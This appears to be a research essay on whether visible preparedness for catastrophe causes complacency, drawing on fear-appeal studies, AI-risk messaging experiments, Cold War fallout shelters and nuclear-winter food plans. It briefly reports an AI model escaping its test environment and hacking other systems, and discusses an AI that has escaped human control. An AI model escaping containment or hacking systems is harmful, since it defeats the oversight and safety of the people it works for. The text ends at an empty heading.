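ORAU warns that fear appeals can backfire if they offer no remedy. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that such appeals were less effective than those with a remedy but did not make people behave worse, and identified no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired. This is some evidence against the worry that an alarming signal will make people do less than they already were.

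*Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) analysed 158 comparisons with 19,736 participants. Messages had an effect on intentions and behaviour of 0.35 standard deviations when they explained that the recommended action worked, and 0.18 when they did not mention whether it worked. Telling people that they were capable of the action made no significant difference. Messages that cast doubt on whether the action worked still had a positive effect of 0.23, although this comes from only 17 comparisons.

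These results may not carry over to AI. About 80% of the messages that Bigsby and Albarracín studied concerned health, where people can often protect themselves by getting vaccinated or using a condom, whereas no voter can regulate an AI company alone. In the 11 comparisons about the environment or society, the effect was only 0.06. This smaller effect has several possible explanations, but it is the better guide to a danger that people can reduce only by acting together.

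### Gloomy messages about the climate

Climate campaigners have argued for years over whether frightening people makes them act or give up. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (2024) tested 11 kinds of message or exercise on 59,440 people in 63 countries. It measured belief in climate change, support for policies, willingness to share information, and effort on a task that led to tree planting. The policies included a carbon tax, according to Norwegian SciTech News (2024).

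A message designed to provoke negative emotions raised willingness to share climate information by 12.1%, more than any other approach tested. But the same message reduced tree planting, which took more work than the few seconds needed to share a post, and lowered support for climate policies among people sceptical of climate change. None of the 11 approaches increased tree planting, so the failure to increase it was not specific to this message. The reduction is still the best evidence here that a doom-laden message can weaken effort. Because sharing rose while tree planting fell, how much people talk about a message can be a misleading measure of its success.

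The exercise that raised policy support the most, by 2.6%, asked people to write a letter to a member of a future generation. Receiving a letter seems to have less effect. In an experiment reported in *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), American parents read AI-written messages presented as letters from the future. The letters increased parents' empathy for people living in 2050, but the researchers detected no change in support for climate policy or in donations to related charities.

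*The As-If Machine* (2026) also reports a benefit from more active involvement. In two experiments, people used a tool to write a personal simulation of a distant danger together with an AI system. This made the danger feel closer than reading an expert's account did, by 0.36 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.38 in the other. The effects on policy attitudes were much less even. Support for protecting satellites from cyberattacks rose by 0.54 standard deviations, but support for science funding rose by only 0.16, and that increase was not significant when the comparison group had written about an unrelated topic.

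These experiments bear on whether a visible shelter could increase efforts to prevent a catastrophe. Walking past a stockpile of food might make a catastrophe easier to imagine than reading an article would. But people can feel close to a danger without supporting a policy against it, so a shelter that only made the danger vivid might not lead to much pressure on politicians.

Telling people that a danger is near may not alarm them. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a March 2024 survey experiment by Menon and Zhang in which some Americans read that job-threatening AI would arrive in 2026, and others read 2030 or 2060. Those given the 2026 date were not significantly more alarmed. Job losses are a far milder danger than extinction, but if a stated date has so little effect, a shelter would probably have to persuade people in some way other than suggesting that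 time is short.

### Warnings that AI could end humanity

One of the earlier experiments on AI comes closest to testing Witte's idea. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* summarises an Oxford master's dissertation on existential risk ("x-risk") from AI. The study randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read a frightening article, a hopeful one about efforts to reduce the risk, one that moved from fear to hope, or nothing. The frightening article raised the share who rated the risk "extremely high" from 2% to 9%. It also increased support for a six-month pause in some AI development more than the other articles did.

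All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. The hopeful article had the highest average, but the differences among the three were not significant. Readers' belief that regulation would work and their finding the article credible helped explain the hopeful article's performance. In the cost model, the frightening article raised readers' estimate of p0 the most, and the hopeful one probably also raised their estimate of k. This suggests that a public warning should include a remedy, but the dissertation is weak evidence for that. It used only one article for each emotion, so something else about the articles could explain the results, and the student who ran the study called it "highly imperfect".

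In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings about extinction draw concern away from present problems such as bias, misinformation and job losses. They ran three preregistered experiments (with hypotheses recorded in advance) with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five headlines with opening lines about existential risks, immediate risks or benefits of AI, except for a control group, which saw none.

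The existential headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risks rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed significance after correction for the number of hypotheses. There was no such drop in the third experiment, which had 4,800 participants. In every group, people thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

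The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* treats this result as an example of a wider pattern in which one worry about AI rarely displaces another. That is encouraging for people who fear that talk of catastrophe uses up public attention. But Hoes and Gilardi studied two dangers, while the argument about shelters concerns two responses to the same danger. A voter can worry about bias and extinction at once, whereas prevention and preparedness may compete for the same budget.

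Extinction may also be a poor subject for a campaign. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans which of 18 messages would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and chose the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs and children scored highest, and existential risk scored lowest of the six themes.

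The study ranked messages against one another without a control group that saw none, so the result cannot show that warnings of extinction discourage anybody. A warning could come last and still win some support. Trippenbach and colleagues are also campaigners who argue for building public pressure around everyday harms, and they asked what people thought would move them, which may differ from what does.

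Trippenbach and colleagues blame the poor showing partly on people's tendency to avoid reminders of death. The evidence on fear appeals gives that explanation little support. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested three predictions from the psychological theory behind it, using a collection of 248 samples, 89 of which received messages that mentioned death, and the data supported none of them. Trippenbach and colleagues also suggest that people struggle to relate an AI takeover to their own lives, which seems more plausible. That explanation gives some reason to think that visible preparations could help, since people know what a stockpile of food is for.

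People may be more open to warnings of catastrophe if they first hear about more familiar problems. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who used dials to record their reactions to messages about AI. The most successful argument for safety rules began with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, moved on to an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others, and ended with future catastrophes. Focus groups are small and nobody randomised the messages, so this approach is promising but still needs to be tested in an experiment.

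A very blunt warning did not visibly make people fatalistic at a Harvard event in March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares survey answers that 89 people gave before and after the event. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. The share who agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, but it had little room to rise further. The respondents had also chosen to attend, and there was no control group. People can also agree that reducing the risk should be a priority without believing that the effort can succeed.

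The event changed newcomers' estimates most. Among people who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it, while none of the self-described experts raised theirs and 20% lowered it. A shelter would probably also influence newcomers most, because people who already know what AI researchers think have less to learn from what those researchers build.

### Fatalism about survival

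Fatalism can also reduce funding for preparedness. People who believe that nobody would survive a nuclear war see no point in paying to feed survivors, and some supporters of research into emergency food suspect that this belief helps keep funding low. The same could happen with AI if most people came to believe that losing control of it meant certain extinction.

People who think an AI catastrophe would be unsurvivable have a strong reason to prevent it and no reason to build a shelter. People who think it survivable but unpreventable have every reason to build one, and a worried voter who sees a shelter imagines that its builders think this way. But experts who had given up on both prevention and survival would build nothing, so a shelter is also evidence that its builders think some people could live through the disaster. A voter who had assumed that losing control of AI meant certain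 death might find that hopeful.

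## Fallout shelters and civil defence in the Cold War

In 1961 the American government tried to persuade the public that people could survive a nuclear war and should prepare for one. Pollsters and sociologists recorded much of the response, so the campaign is one of the best historical tests of whether visible preparation causes complacency or despair.

Atomic Archive's *The Effects of Nuclear War* describes American civil defence, the protection of civilians from the effects of war, as largely a series of reactions to Soviet weapons. Once the Soviet Union had hydrogen bombs, short evacuations and modest blast shelters could no longer protect people in cities. A nuclear explosion near the ground also produces fallout, radioactive dust that the wind carries away. A family outside the blast zone might still survive the fallout by sheltering behind enough concrete or earth, with food and water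 for two weeks.

Americans disagreed about how to prevent nuclear war. Most officials relied on deterrence, the threat to retaliate so heavily that nobody would dare to attack. Peace campaigners wanted treaties to limit weapons and weapons tests. Shelters could therefore weaken one approach while strengthening the other.

### The campaign of 1961

President Kennedy (1961) asked Congress for $207 million for civil defence in *Report on the Berlin Crisis*, a televised speech on 25 July, when the Soviet Union was threatening to end Western access to West Berlin. The money was mainly for marking and stocking shelter space in existing buildings and improving the warning system. It was about 6% of the $3.45 billion he wanted to add to the defence budget. He called shelter a kind of "insurance" and hoped to let every citizen know what steps to take "without delay".

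Many listeners took this as a call to build shelters. American Heritage's *When Bunkers Last In The Backyard Bloom—d* recounts that officials distributed 22 million copies of a manual on family shelters, and that Life magazine ran a feature on surviving fallout with a letter from Kennedy urging Americans to consider it seriously. Life estimated that 94% of the population could survive a Soviet attack if everyone had a shelter. Willard Libby, a Nobel laureate, announced that he had built one in his garden for $30, but a brush fire later destroyed part of it.

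Very few families built a shelter. In Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, officials had handed out 260,000 manuals, and 19 people had applied for a permit to build a home shelter by mid-November. Estimates of the share of Americans with a shelter range from 0.4% to 2.2%. *The Atomic American* (Robey, 2017) cites the lowest figure from a 1962 study, Gizmodo gives 1.4% for the same year, and Brodie's analysis of a national sample of 1,434 people gives the highest. The higher figures may include people who had only chosen a corner of the basement. *The American Public and the Fallout-Shelter Issue* (Levine and Modell, 1964) reports on a survey of nine north-eastern communities in which some people who said they had built a shelter had altered nothing.

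Interest in fallout shelters collapsed before the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. A Chicago manufacturer estimated in May that some 600 shelter firms had gone out of business. In July, according to Realtime1960s' *President Kennedy Pushes Fallout Shelters*, Kennedy complained that "when the skies are clear, no one is interested". The crisis did not revive interest. Smith (2003), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis and U.S. Public Opinion*, reports a survey of two Illinois communities during and just after the crisis, in which only about 4% of people had done anything for their safety or survival because of it. In a national poll the following January, 41% picked fallout shelters as the least important of eight issues facing the country. Portland, Oregon, which had led other cities in planning for an attack, closed its whole civil defence programme in 1963.

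The cost, along with reports of leaking shelters and vanished contractors, put many families off. But the loudest argument was about who would get in. A Texas hardware dealer told reporters that he had equipped his shelter with rifles to keep the neighbours out. A Jesuit priest defended using violence to turn people away, and clergy across the country denounced him. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith wrote to Kennedy that shelters were a design for saving Republicans, who lived in the suburbs, and sacrificing Democrats, who lived in the cities. By early 1962 the government had switched its emphasis to community shelters.

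Levine and Modell's team interviewed 76 households that said they had shelters, along with many of their neighbours. Most owners expected to admit as many neighbours as they could, and only a small minority endorsed using force against the uninvited. Three in four owners said their neighbours knew about the shelter. Almost all the neighbours were indifferent to it, though some of the poorer ones seemed to resent it as they might an expensive car. Shelters were the most visible kind of preparation, but the people living closest to them apparently inferred very little from them about the chance of war.

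### Did the campaign frighten people?

Gallup repeatedly asked Americans whether they expected another world war within five years. The figures Smith collected show that fear rose and fell with events.

| Date of poll | Expected a world war within five years | Recent events |
|---|---|---|
| August 1959 | 19% | |
| July 1960 | 47% | Soviet forces shoot down an American U-2 spy plane |
| March 1961 | 32% | |
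| May 1961 | 44% | Failed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs |
| September 1961 | 53% | Berlin crisis, shelter campaign, Soviet nuclear tests resume |
| April 1963 | 24% | Peaceful end of the Cuban missile crisis |

The September figure is the highest of the early 1960s, and the shelter campaign may have contributed to it. One Chicago housewife told a reporter that Kennedy's speech became frightening when he started talking about bomb shelters. But the share expecting war had risen by 12 points between March and May, before the speech, and rose by only 9 more by September, by which time East Germany had also sealed the border in Berlin. Nobody can separate the campaign's effect from that of the crisis that prompted it.

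Any alarm was also short-lived. In a separate Gallup question, 49% of Americans said there was much danger of a world war a few weeks before Kennedy's speech. Eleven months later, after the manuals, the Life feature and the quarrels about guns, 37% did. If people had read the shelters as evidence that officials privately expected war, the fear should have outlasted the Berlin crisis.

Some Americans were fatalistic. An Omaha resident told the New York Times that there was no point in worrying because "we're all going to be dead in the first five minutes anyway". Levine and Modell found that people who had never seriously considered a shelter were less likely to think they could personally do anything about the threat of war. But those people were also poorer, and most gave practical reasons, such as having no money or no land, or seeing no immediate danger. The public did not give up on diplomacy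 either. The share of Americans who thought a peaceful settlement with the Soviet Union was possible was 50% in December 1960, 53% in January 1962 and 61% in December 1962.

### Did it make them complacent?

People did think shelters made war more survivable. In early 1963, 35% of people in the nine communities thought their neighbours would have at least an even chance of surviving a nuclear attack, and 71% thought so if they were in fallout shelters. The worry about complacency also depends on people who believed this caring less about avoiding war, and the survey gives little support for that. The people most worried about war were the most likely to favour shelters, and support rose slightly after interviewers asked a series of questions about nuclear war.

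However, shelter owners were more likely than other people to accept armed force as a legitimate instrument of policy, and they tended to oppose moving money from weapons to medical research. Owning a shelter might have made them more accepting of force. But it seems likelier that people who already expected force to play a part in the world were more willing to build shelters, since few owners had much confidence that their shelters would save them. Owners were also as supportive as everyone else of a world organisation that could limit the use of force.

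The clearest complacency in the survey was that 71% of respondents thought the United States could successfully defend itself against a missile attack, which it could not. This belief had little to do with shelters, as most who held it trusted in the country's ability to deter an attack or in defences that already existed.

Civil defence took little money from prevention. Evans (1990), in *Civil Defense Home Shelters*, puts American spending on it at $2.6 billion between 1950 and 1985, or about $74 million a year, while Kennedy's 1961 defence budget alone was $47.5 billion. Evans quotes Defence Secretary Robert McNamara telling Congress in 1964 that a shelter programme could save more lives per dollar than further increases in offensive or defensive forces. Congress still declined to pay for new shelters. By November 1963 the government had found shelter space for 110 million people in existing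 buildings and stocked enough of it for 14 million.

### Lessons about fallout

The government's advice had an unplanned side effect. To explain why families needed concrete walls, officials had to explain fallout, which open-air bomb tests also produced. Heibel (2023) argues in *Unintended Protection Factor* that federal pamphlets, seminars and shelter design competitions made Americans acutely aware of what the tests were doing and sceptical of the policy behind them. Heibel's evidence is largely government records and newspapers from around Chicago, which can show what people read and wrote but not how many changed their minds because of a pamphlet.

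Levine and Modell's survey is consistent with the idea but does not prove it. The more people knew about the nuclear age, the less they favoured shelters. Among better-off and better-educated people, those who had seen more coverage of shelters were also more sceptical, although reading the government's booklets was associated with slightly more favourable opinions. So if knowledge turned people against official policy, much of that knowledge probably came from journalists and scientists.

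Protests against civil defence drills link preparation to prevention more directly. Operation Alert, an annual government drill, required people to take cover from an imaginary attack. Robey describes how two New York mothers, Mary Sharmat and Janice Smith, refused to take part in 1959 and then organised other parents. By one historian's count, about 2,000 people across the city defied the 1960 drill, many of them with children. The organisers had correctly guessed that police would not want to arrest whole families. Sharmat and Smith were later early members of Women Strike for Peace, which campaigned against the arms race and nuclear testing from late 1961. The drill had given people who had never joined a peace group something local and concrete to object to.

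In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Civil defence was probably one of several sources of public support for it. Americans had shown interest in a ban since the mid-1950s, and the superpowers had voluntarily paused testing from 1958 to 1961, before the shelter craze. The missile crisis then gave both governments a strong reason to reach an agreement. The treaty ended most of the fallout that had alarmed parents, but both countries went on testing underground and building weapons. Teaching people about fallout helped to create pressure against fallout, which is narrower than pressure against nuclear war.

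### Protecting the hostages

Strategists had another objection to shelters, which did not depend on public opinion. By the end of the 1950s each superpower could absorb a nuclear attack and still destroy much of the other. Neither dared to strike, because its own people were exposed to retaliation. If one country then sheltered its people, it would have less to fear from retaliation, and its rival might see the shelters as preparation for war.

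An example with invented numbers shows when this argument holds. Suppose a government fears a surprise attack that would kill 100 million of its people. Striking first would destroy some of the enemy's missiles, so retaliation would kill 60 million. If the government cared only about its own dead, it would strike first once it thought an enemy attack more than 60% likely.

Shelters that halved both death tolls, to 50 million and 30 million, would leave that threshold at 60%. But they may work better against a weak, uncoordinated retaliation than against a full attack. If they cut deaths from a full attack from 100 million to 80 million, and deaths from retaliation from 60 million to 20 million, the government would strike first once it thought an attack more than 25% likely. The enemy can make the same calculation, so it would have more reason to fear a first strike and therefore more reason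 to launch one itself.

The calculation is different when the enemy is threatening an ally. Suppose the government would accept up to 40 million deaths to save that ally. It would back down if it expected 60 million, but would be willing to fight if shelters halved the toll to 30 million. In this case, any shelter that works makes the government more willing to go to war, which is what the best-known advocate of civil defence wanted.

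Herman Kahn, a strategist at the research organisation RAND, distinguished three kinds of deterrence in *The Nature and Feasibility of War and Deterrence* (1960): deterring a direct attack on one's own country; deterring extreme provocations short of that, such as an invasion of Western Europe; and deterring lesser aggression by using limited means to make it unprofitable. Kahn thought the threat of mutual destruction could deter only direct attacks. If the United States would not accept a Soviet retaliatory blow whatever the provocation, he wrote, it had in effect signed a non-aggression treaty "with almost 200,000,000 American hostages to guarantee performance". American threats would then be empty, and the Soviet Union could take Berlin.

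Kahn's remedy was the ability to fight a nuclear war, survive it and, if necessary, start one. Civil defence was part of that, and he also saw it as insurance against a war that nobody intended. He also cared about prevention. He thought the world unlikely to survive several decades of an uncontrolled arms race and wanted agreements with Moscow, but he believed Soviet leaders would make them only with an opponent who looked competent and hard to blackmail.

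Kennedy rejected half of this case. In his *Special Message To Congress* (1961), delivered two months before the Berlin speech, he said that civil defence could not deter a nuclear attack. Strong American retaliatory forces would deter one without it, and it could not make up for weak ones. He justified shelters as protection against an irrational attack, a miscalculation or an accident. This rationale gave the Soviet Union much less to fear, although Moscow had to rely on his word that this was the shelters' real purpose.

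Other supporters of shelters were less careful. Robey quotes an article in the conservative magazine National Review arguing that the president would find it easier to use nuclear weapons if shelters had reduced the damage to the country. The psychologist Erich Fromm agreed, but saw this as a reason to oppose shelters, writing that "what we gain in political deterrence we pay for in increased probability of war". The chemist and campaigner Linus Pauling thought the same money would save more lives if spent on making war less likely. A reader of the Christian Science Monitor worried about what shelters would signal, saying that to build them was to admit "that the deterrent does not deter".

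Several critics expected shelters to lead to an arms race rather than a war. An analyst at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology warned that a "defense race" could be as destabilising as a race in weapons, and military experts pointed out that Moscow could cancel out American shelters by building more and bigger missiles. Publicly, the Soviet response was contemptuous. Time reported in 1962 that Marshal Rodion Malinovsky, the Soviet defence minister, had called shelters "coffins and tombs prepared in advance". A minister has obvious reasons to belittle an enemy's defences, so his remark is weak evidence of what Soviet planners privately feared.

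### The quarrel over Soviet shelters

In the 1970s the same argument returned, this time about Soviet preparations. The Soviet Union had a large civil defence organisation, with shelters for leaders and key workers and plans to evacuate its cities. In 1976 Paul Nitze, a former American arms negotiator, cited a Soviet manual's estimate that these measures would limit deaths to 3 or 4% of the population. If that was true, Moscow might win a confrontation by evacuating its cities and daring Washington to continue. T. K. Jones of the aircraft maker Boeing argued that Soviet industry could recover from a nuclear war within a few years.

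Critics replied that the Soviet plans existed mainly on paper, and that American missiles could be aimed at the places where evacuees gathered. A joint committee of the U.S. Congress opened its first review of civil preparedness in over two decades. The U.S. government was seeking civil defence measures as part of a posture for fighting limited nuclear wars. Scientific American's *Limited Nuclear War* presented calculations suggesting that any militarily significant strike would cause so many casualties that the idea made no sense.

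The most useful judgement comes from the Central Intelligence Agency's 1978 assessment of the Soviet civil defence programme. The agency thought the programme could save many lives if the Soviet Union had time to evacuate. But it concluded that Soviet leaders could not be confident of how well the programme would work, and that it was unlikely to embolden them to run a higher risk of nuclear war. This was an outside estimate of the leaders' thinking, made during a heated political dispute, but the agency had no reason to play down a Soviet advantage, and later events gave little cause to revise its view.

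The argument that shelters make a first strike more attractive assumes that a government knows how many people they will save. Nobody had ever tested a national shelter system in a nuclear war, and a leader unsure whether 20 million or 100 million people would die would be much less emboldened by the lower figure than the calculation implies. Shelters may be worth having as insurance and still be far too unreliable for a government to count on when deciding whether to strike first.

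### Evacuation plans and a leaflet

The United States responded with its own evacuation scheme, called crisis relocation. If war seemed near, people in likely target areas would drive to small towns and stay there until the danger passed. In 1982 Ronald Reagan's administration asked Congress for $4.2 billion over seven years for a civil defence programme centred on relocation.

The plan had a weakness that permanent shelters do not. Moving tens of millions of people takes days, and Soviet satellites would have seen it. Soviet leaders would then have had to decide whether the Americans were frightened or about to attack, and would have had a few days in which attacking first would still have given them an advantage. An American president would have faced the same problem if Moscow had emptied its cities. The two governments could have pushed each other towards war even if neither intended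 to attack.

The scheme also provoked opposition from the people it was meant to protect, and many cities and counties refused to plan for it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, sent its residents a booklet explaining that the only defence against nuclear weapons was to prevent their use. Jones, by then a Pentagon official, added to the opposition by telling a journalist that Americans could survive by digging holes and covering them with doors and earth, provided there were enough shovels. In November 1982, eight of the nine states that voted on a nuclear weapons freeze backed it. The administration's talk of fighting and winning a nuclear war did more than relocation to build the freeze movement, but relocation brought the subject of nuclear war to town councils, which had no say over missiles. Congress gave the programme much less than Reagan had asked for, and the government dropped relocation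 in the mid-1980s.

Britain had a similar experience on a smaller budget. Its government had prepared a booklet, *Protect and Survive*, to send to every household if war seemed imminent. It told families to build an "inner refuge" by leaning doors against an indoor wall, to whitewash the windows and to store food and water for two weeks. Journalists learned of the booklet, and after the resulting publicity the government put it on sale in 1980. People who read the instructions in peacetime found them absurd or terrifying. The historian E. P. Thompson responded with a pamphlet called *Protest and Survive*. The booklet was widely mocked, and it helped the peace movement recruit supporters.

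National membership of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament rose from about 4,000 in 1979 to about 100,000 by the mid-1980s. Local councils declared themselves nuclear-free zones, and in 1982 the government called off a national civil defence exercise because so many councils would not take part. Most of this had causes other than the booklet *Protect and Survive*. In December 1979 NATO had decided to base new American cruise missiles in Europe, many of them in Britain, and East–West relations were deteriorating after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Countries that were due to receive missiles but had no *Protect and Survive*, such as West Germany and the Netherlands, also had enormous protests.

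The booklet is still the clearest case of a preparedness measure strengthening a demand for prevention. Its bad advice made people angry rather than fatalistic. They could see that a door against a wall would not save them from a hydrogen bomb, so the booklet made the threat vivid without making it seem survivable. A persuasive booklet might have provoked much less anger. The protesters did not get what they wanted at the time. Margaret Thatcher's government won re-election in June 1983, and the cruise missiles arrived that November.

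### Did shelters make governments bolder?

There is no clear case of a government running a greater risk of war because its people had shelters. But Kennedy did consider civilian protection during the Cuban missile crisis. On 23 October 1962, in a meeting he secretly recorded, he asked Steuart Pittman, the Pentagon official in charge of civil defence, whether the government could evacuate cities within range of the Cuban missiles before an American invasion. Pittman answered that the existing protection was in the cities and that the countryside had almost none. Kennedy did not invade. He had several stronger reasons for holding back, but his question suggests that Kahn and Fromm were right to think a president would care how well civilians were protected.

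Most countries that built shelters on a large scale were in no position to start a nuclear war. Switzerland was neutral and had no nuclear weapons. Sweden and Finland also sheltered much of their populations, and Sweden was one of the most active governments in disarmament talks. Their neighbours never treated these shelters as a threat. These cases disprove the idea that a nation that protects its people must become reckless or lose interest in peace. They do little to test the strategists' argument, which concerns countries that could strike first.

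China's shelters come closer to testing the argument that protection destabilises deterrence. After border clashes with the Soviet Union in 1969, Mao Zedong ordered a vast tunnelling programme under Chinese cities. China had nuclear weapons by then and kept its 1964 pledge never to use them first. But its arsenal was too small to disarm the Soviet Union, so the tunnels gave it no realistic opportunity for a first strike. The United States and the Soviet Union, which had the capacity to disarm an opponent or came near it, never built anything like the Swiss system. The argument has therefore never been tested in the conditions where it would be most likely to hold.

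Governments did accept a version of this argument for missile defence. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that strictly limited systems for shooting down incoming missiles, partly because each feared that the other's defences would set off a race in offensive weapons. The treaty did not cover civil defence, evidently because negotiators thought shelters were less dangerous or too hard to limit.

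### What changes when the threat is an AI system

The hostage argument does not apply between people and an AI system that has escaped their control. Such a system has no cities or citizens that people could threaten in retaliation, so there is no balance of threats for shelters to upset. If anything, part of Kahn's reasoning supports preparing, since a government's threat to order an emergency shutdown is more believable if the country has the reserves to get through it.

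Rival governments, however, do deter one another. A country that stores food and backup power against an AI emergency can also better withstand a cyberattack or a blockade. If two states are racing to build advanced AI, and each holds back partly because the other could sabotage its power grid, one country's reserves may look to the other like preparation for a confrontation. The worked example suggests that the danger depends on what else the country is building. A rival could easily mistake reserves for aggression if the country were also rushing to build advanced AI in secret, but would be unlikely to if its AI programme were slower and more open.

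Timing also matters. Routine Swiss building gave foreign governments no cause for alarm, whereas crisis relocation would have moved people suddenly at the most dangerous moment. If a government began filling warehouses shortly before its leading company finished a powerful new model, rivals would have reason to suspect that it expected trouble and meant to go ahead anyway. Competing companies would watch one another for similar signs, such as a laboratory moving its staff to a secure site, and might speed up their own work in response. Stores built up over decades would give rivals much less reason to react.

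## Emergency food for a nuclear winter

A fallout shelter held about two weeks of food, but a large nuclear war could ruin harvests for years. Soot from burning cities would rise into the upper atmosphere, block sunlight and cool the ground, an effect called nuclear winter that scientists warned of in the 1980s. People who want to prepare for it face the same objection that shelter builders did. One group of researchers has tried to calculate how much of the benefit of preparing would be lost to this moral hazard, and theirs appears to be the only published attempt to do so for any catastrophe.

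### Feeding people without normal sunlight

The explosions in a nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people, and the collapse of farming could kill ten times as many, according to the atmospheric scientist Brian Toon in CISAC's summary of a Stanford lecture, *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026). *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) likewise concludes that soot would largely suppress crops for the first several years.

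Ross (2025) reports in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that scientists still disagree about how severe a nuclear winter would be. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a study ordered by the US Congress, finds the greatest uncertainty in how cities would burn and how people would respond. Errors at each step of the analysis carry over into the next.

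The world has roughly half a year of food in storage. *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate that about 90% of the people who survived a nuclear war would starve if soot blocked the sun for five years. The estimate assumes that trade continues but nobody sends aid or migrates. Storing five to ten years of food for everyone would be very expensive, and filling the stores quickly would raise prices and leave millions more people malnourished.

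Denkenberger and several co-authors work with the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a non-profit organisation that studies "resilient foods", which people could produce with much less sunlight. Some come from plants that have already grown. Mushrooms can live on wood, cattle can eat leaves and crop residues, and enzymes can turn plant fibre into sugar. Others use a different source of energy. For example, bacteria can feed on natural gas and make protein, which companies already sell as animal feed. Seaweed and simple greenhouses in the tropics could use the sunlight that remained.

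Denkenberger and colleagues calculate that these foods could supply everyone's calories several times over. Most factories outside the warring countries would still work, so people could convert some of them to make food. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) concludes that industrial food could probably feed the United States with some warning, and that gas-eating bacteria are among the most scalable sources. But it chose the United States because few countries are better placed, so the result is weak evidence about poorer ones. There is also little field evidence, and *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* recommends pilot trials under simulated nuclear winter conditions.

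### The estimate

Denkenberger and colleagues use "moral hazard" to mean a form of crowding out, in which awareness of a food plan makes nuclear war more likely or more intense. They think a leader deciding whether to launch in a crisis would give little thought to countries outside the war. They are more concerned about the size of arsenals, because Mikhail Gorbachev said studies of nuclear winter were one reason he reduced the Soviet stockpile. If leaders stopped fearing a worldwide famine, they might keep more weapons.

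The calculation starts from the number of deaths people expected in a nuclear war, which rose about tenfold, from hundreds of millions to billions, after the research on nuclear winter. Arsenals then fell by about 20% before the end of the Cold War. Denkenberger and colleagues estimate that this reduced potential damage by only about 10%, because the warheads removed would have hit places with fewer people and less to burn. They ignore later cuts, which probably had more to do with better relations.

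They divide the 10% fall in damage by the rise in expected deaths, which they treat as 1000%. This gives an elasticity of 0.01, meaning that damage falls by 0.01% for each 1% rise in expected deaths. They conclude that moral hazard would cancel about 1% of the benefit of preparing.

### Checking the arithmetic

A tenfold rise is an increase of 900%, but that error hardly matters. The larger problem is that a food plan would reverse the rise, and a drop from billions of deaths to hundreds of millions is a fall of 90%. Suppose fear of famine led leaders to shrink their arsenals, cutting potential damage from 100 to 90. If a food plan removed that fear completely and they restored their old arsenals, potential damage would rise from 90 to 100, or about 11%.

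Dividing one percentage by another works well only for small changes. For a change as large as tenfold, logarithms give a more consistent answer:

ln(1/0.9) / ln(10) ≈ 0.046

This elasticity is more than four times the published one. It gives the same 11% whether expected deaths rise tenfold or fall back again.

An 11% increase in potential damage does not cancel 11% of the benefit, however. Suppose a war would kill 300 million people directly and 2.7 billion through famine. A perfect food plan would save all 2.7 billion, while the larger arsenals would raise direct deaths to about 333 million. The extra 33 million deaths are about 1.2% of the number saved, so the published figure of 1% is nearly right for a perfect plan, but only by coincidence. The extra deaths would occur in the countries under attack, while most of the lives saved would be elsewhere.

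An imperfect plan loses a larger share of its benefit, and a much larger share if leaders overestimate how well it would work. The table assumes that larger arsenals increase famine deaths and direct deaths in the same proportion.

| True cut in total deaths | Share of benefit lost if leaders judge the plan correctly | Share of benefit lost if leaders think it cuts deaths by 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
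| 50% | 3.2% | 11% |
| 30% | 3.8% | 26% |
| 20% | 4.1% | 44% |
| 10% | 4.3% | 100% |

So the corrected figures only slightly weaken the case for preparing if leaders are realistic about how well the foods would work. But if leaders trust the plan completely and it cuts deaths by less than 10%, having it makes the world worse off.

A plan that exists only on paper could easily be too weak to feed everyone. Denkenberger and Pearce (2016), in *Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Alternate Food to Address Agricultural Catastrophes Globally*, guessed that an international plan alone would have a 1 to 10% chance of feeding everyone after a 10% fall in world harvests, and that research and development outside the laboratory would raise the chance to between 7 and 70%. A nuclear winter would be much harder to handle. Governments that announced a plan before anyone had tested the foods would therefore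 run the greatest risk of false reassurance.

### The chance of war

The 1% estimate concerns only the size of arsenals. Denkenberger and colleagues may be right that leaders in a crisis would think little about distant countries, but a nuclear winter would also starve the attacker's own people. Even a first strike that met no retaliation could ruin the attacker's harvests. A plan to feed the population would reduce that harm and so weaken a reason not to attack, which is the strategists' old worry about fallout shelters.

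With the perfect plan in the example, total deaths fall from 3 billion to 333 million, so the plan would do more harm than good only if it made war more than nine times as likely. If the plan cut deaths by only 30% but leaders thought it cut them by 90%, an increase of about 29% in the chance of war would be enough. Nobody knows whether a food plan could raise the chance of war by even that much.

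### What the models do with it

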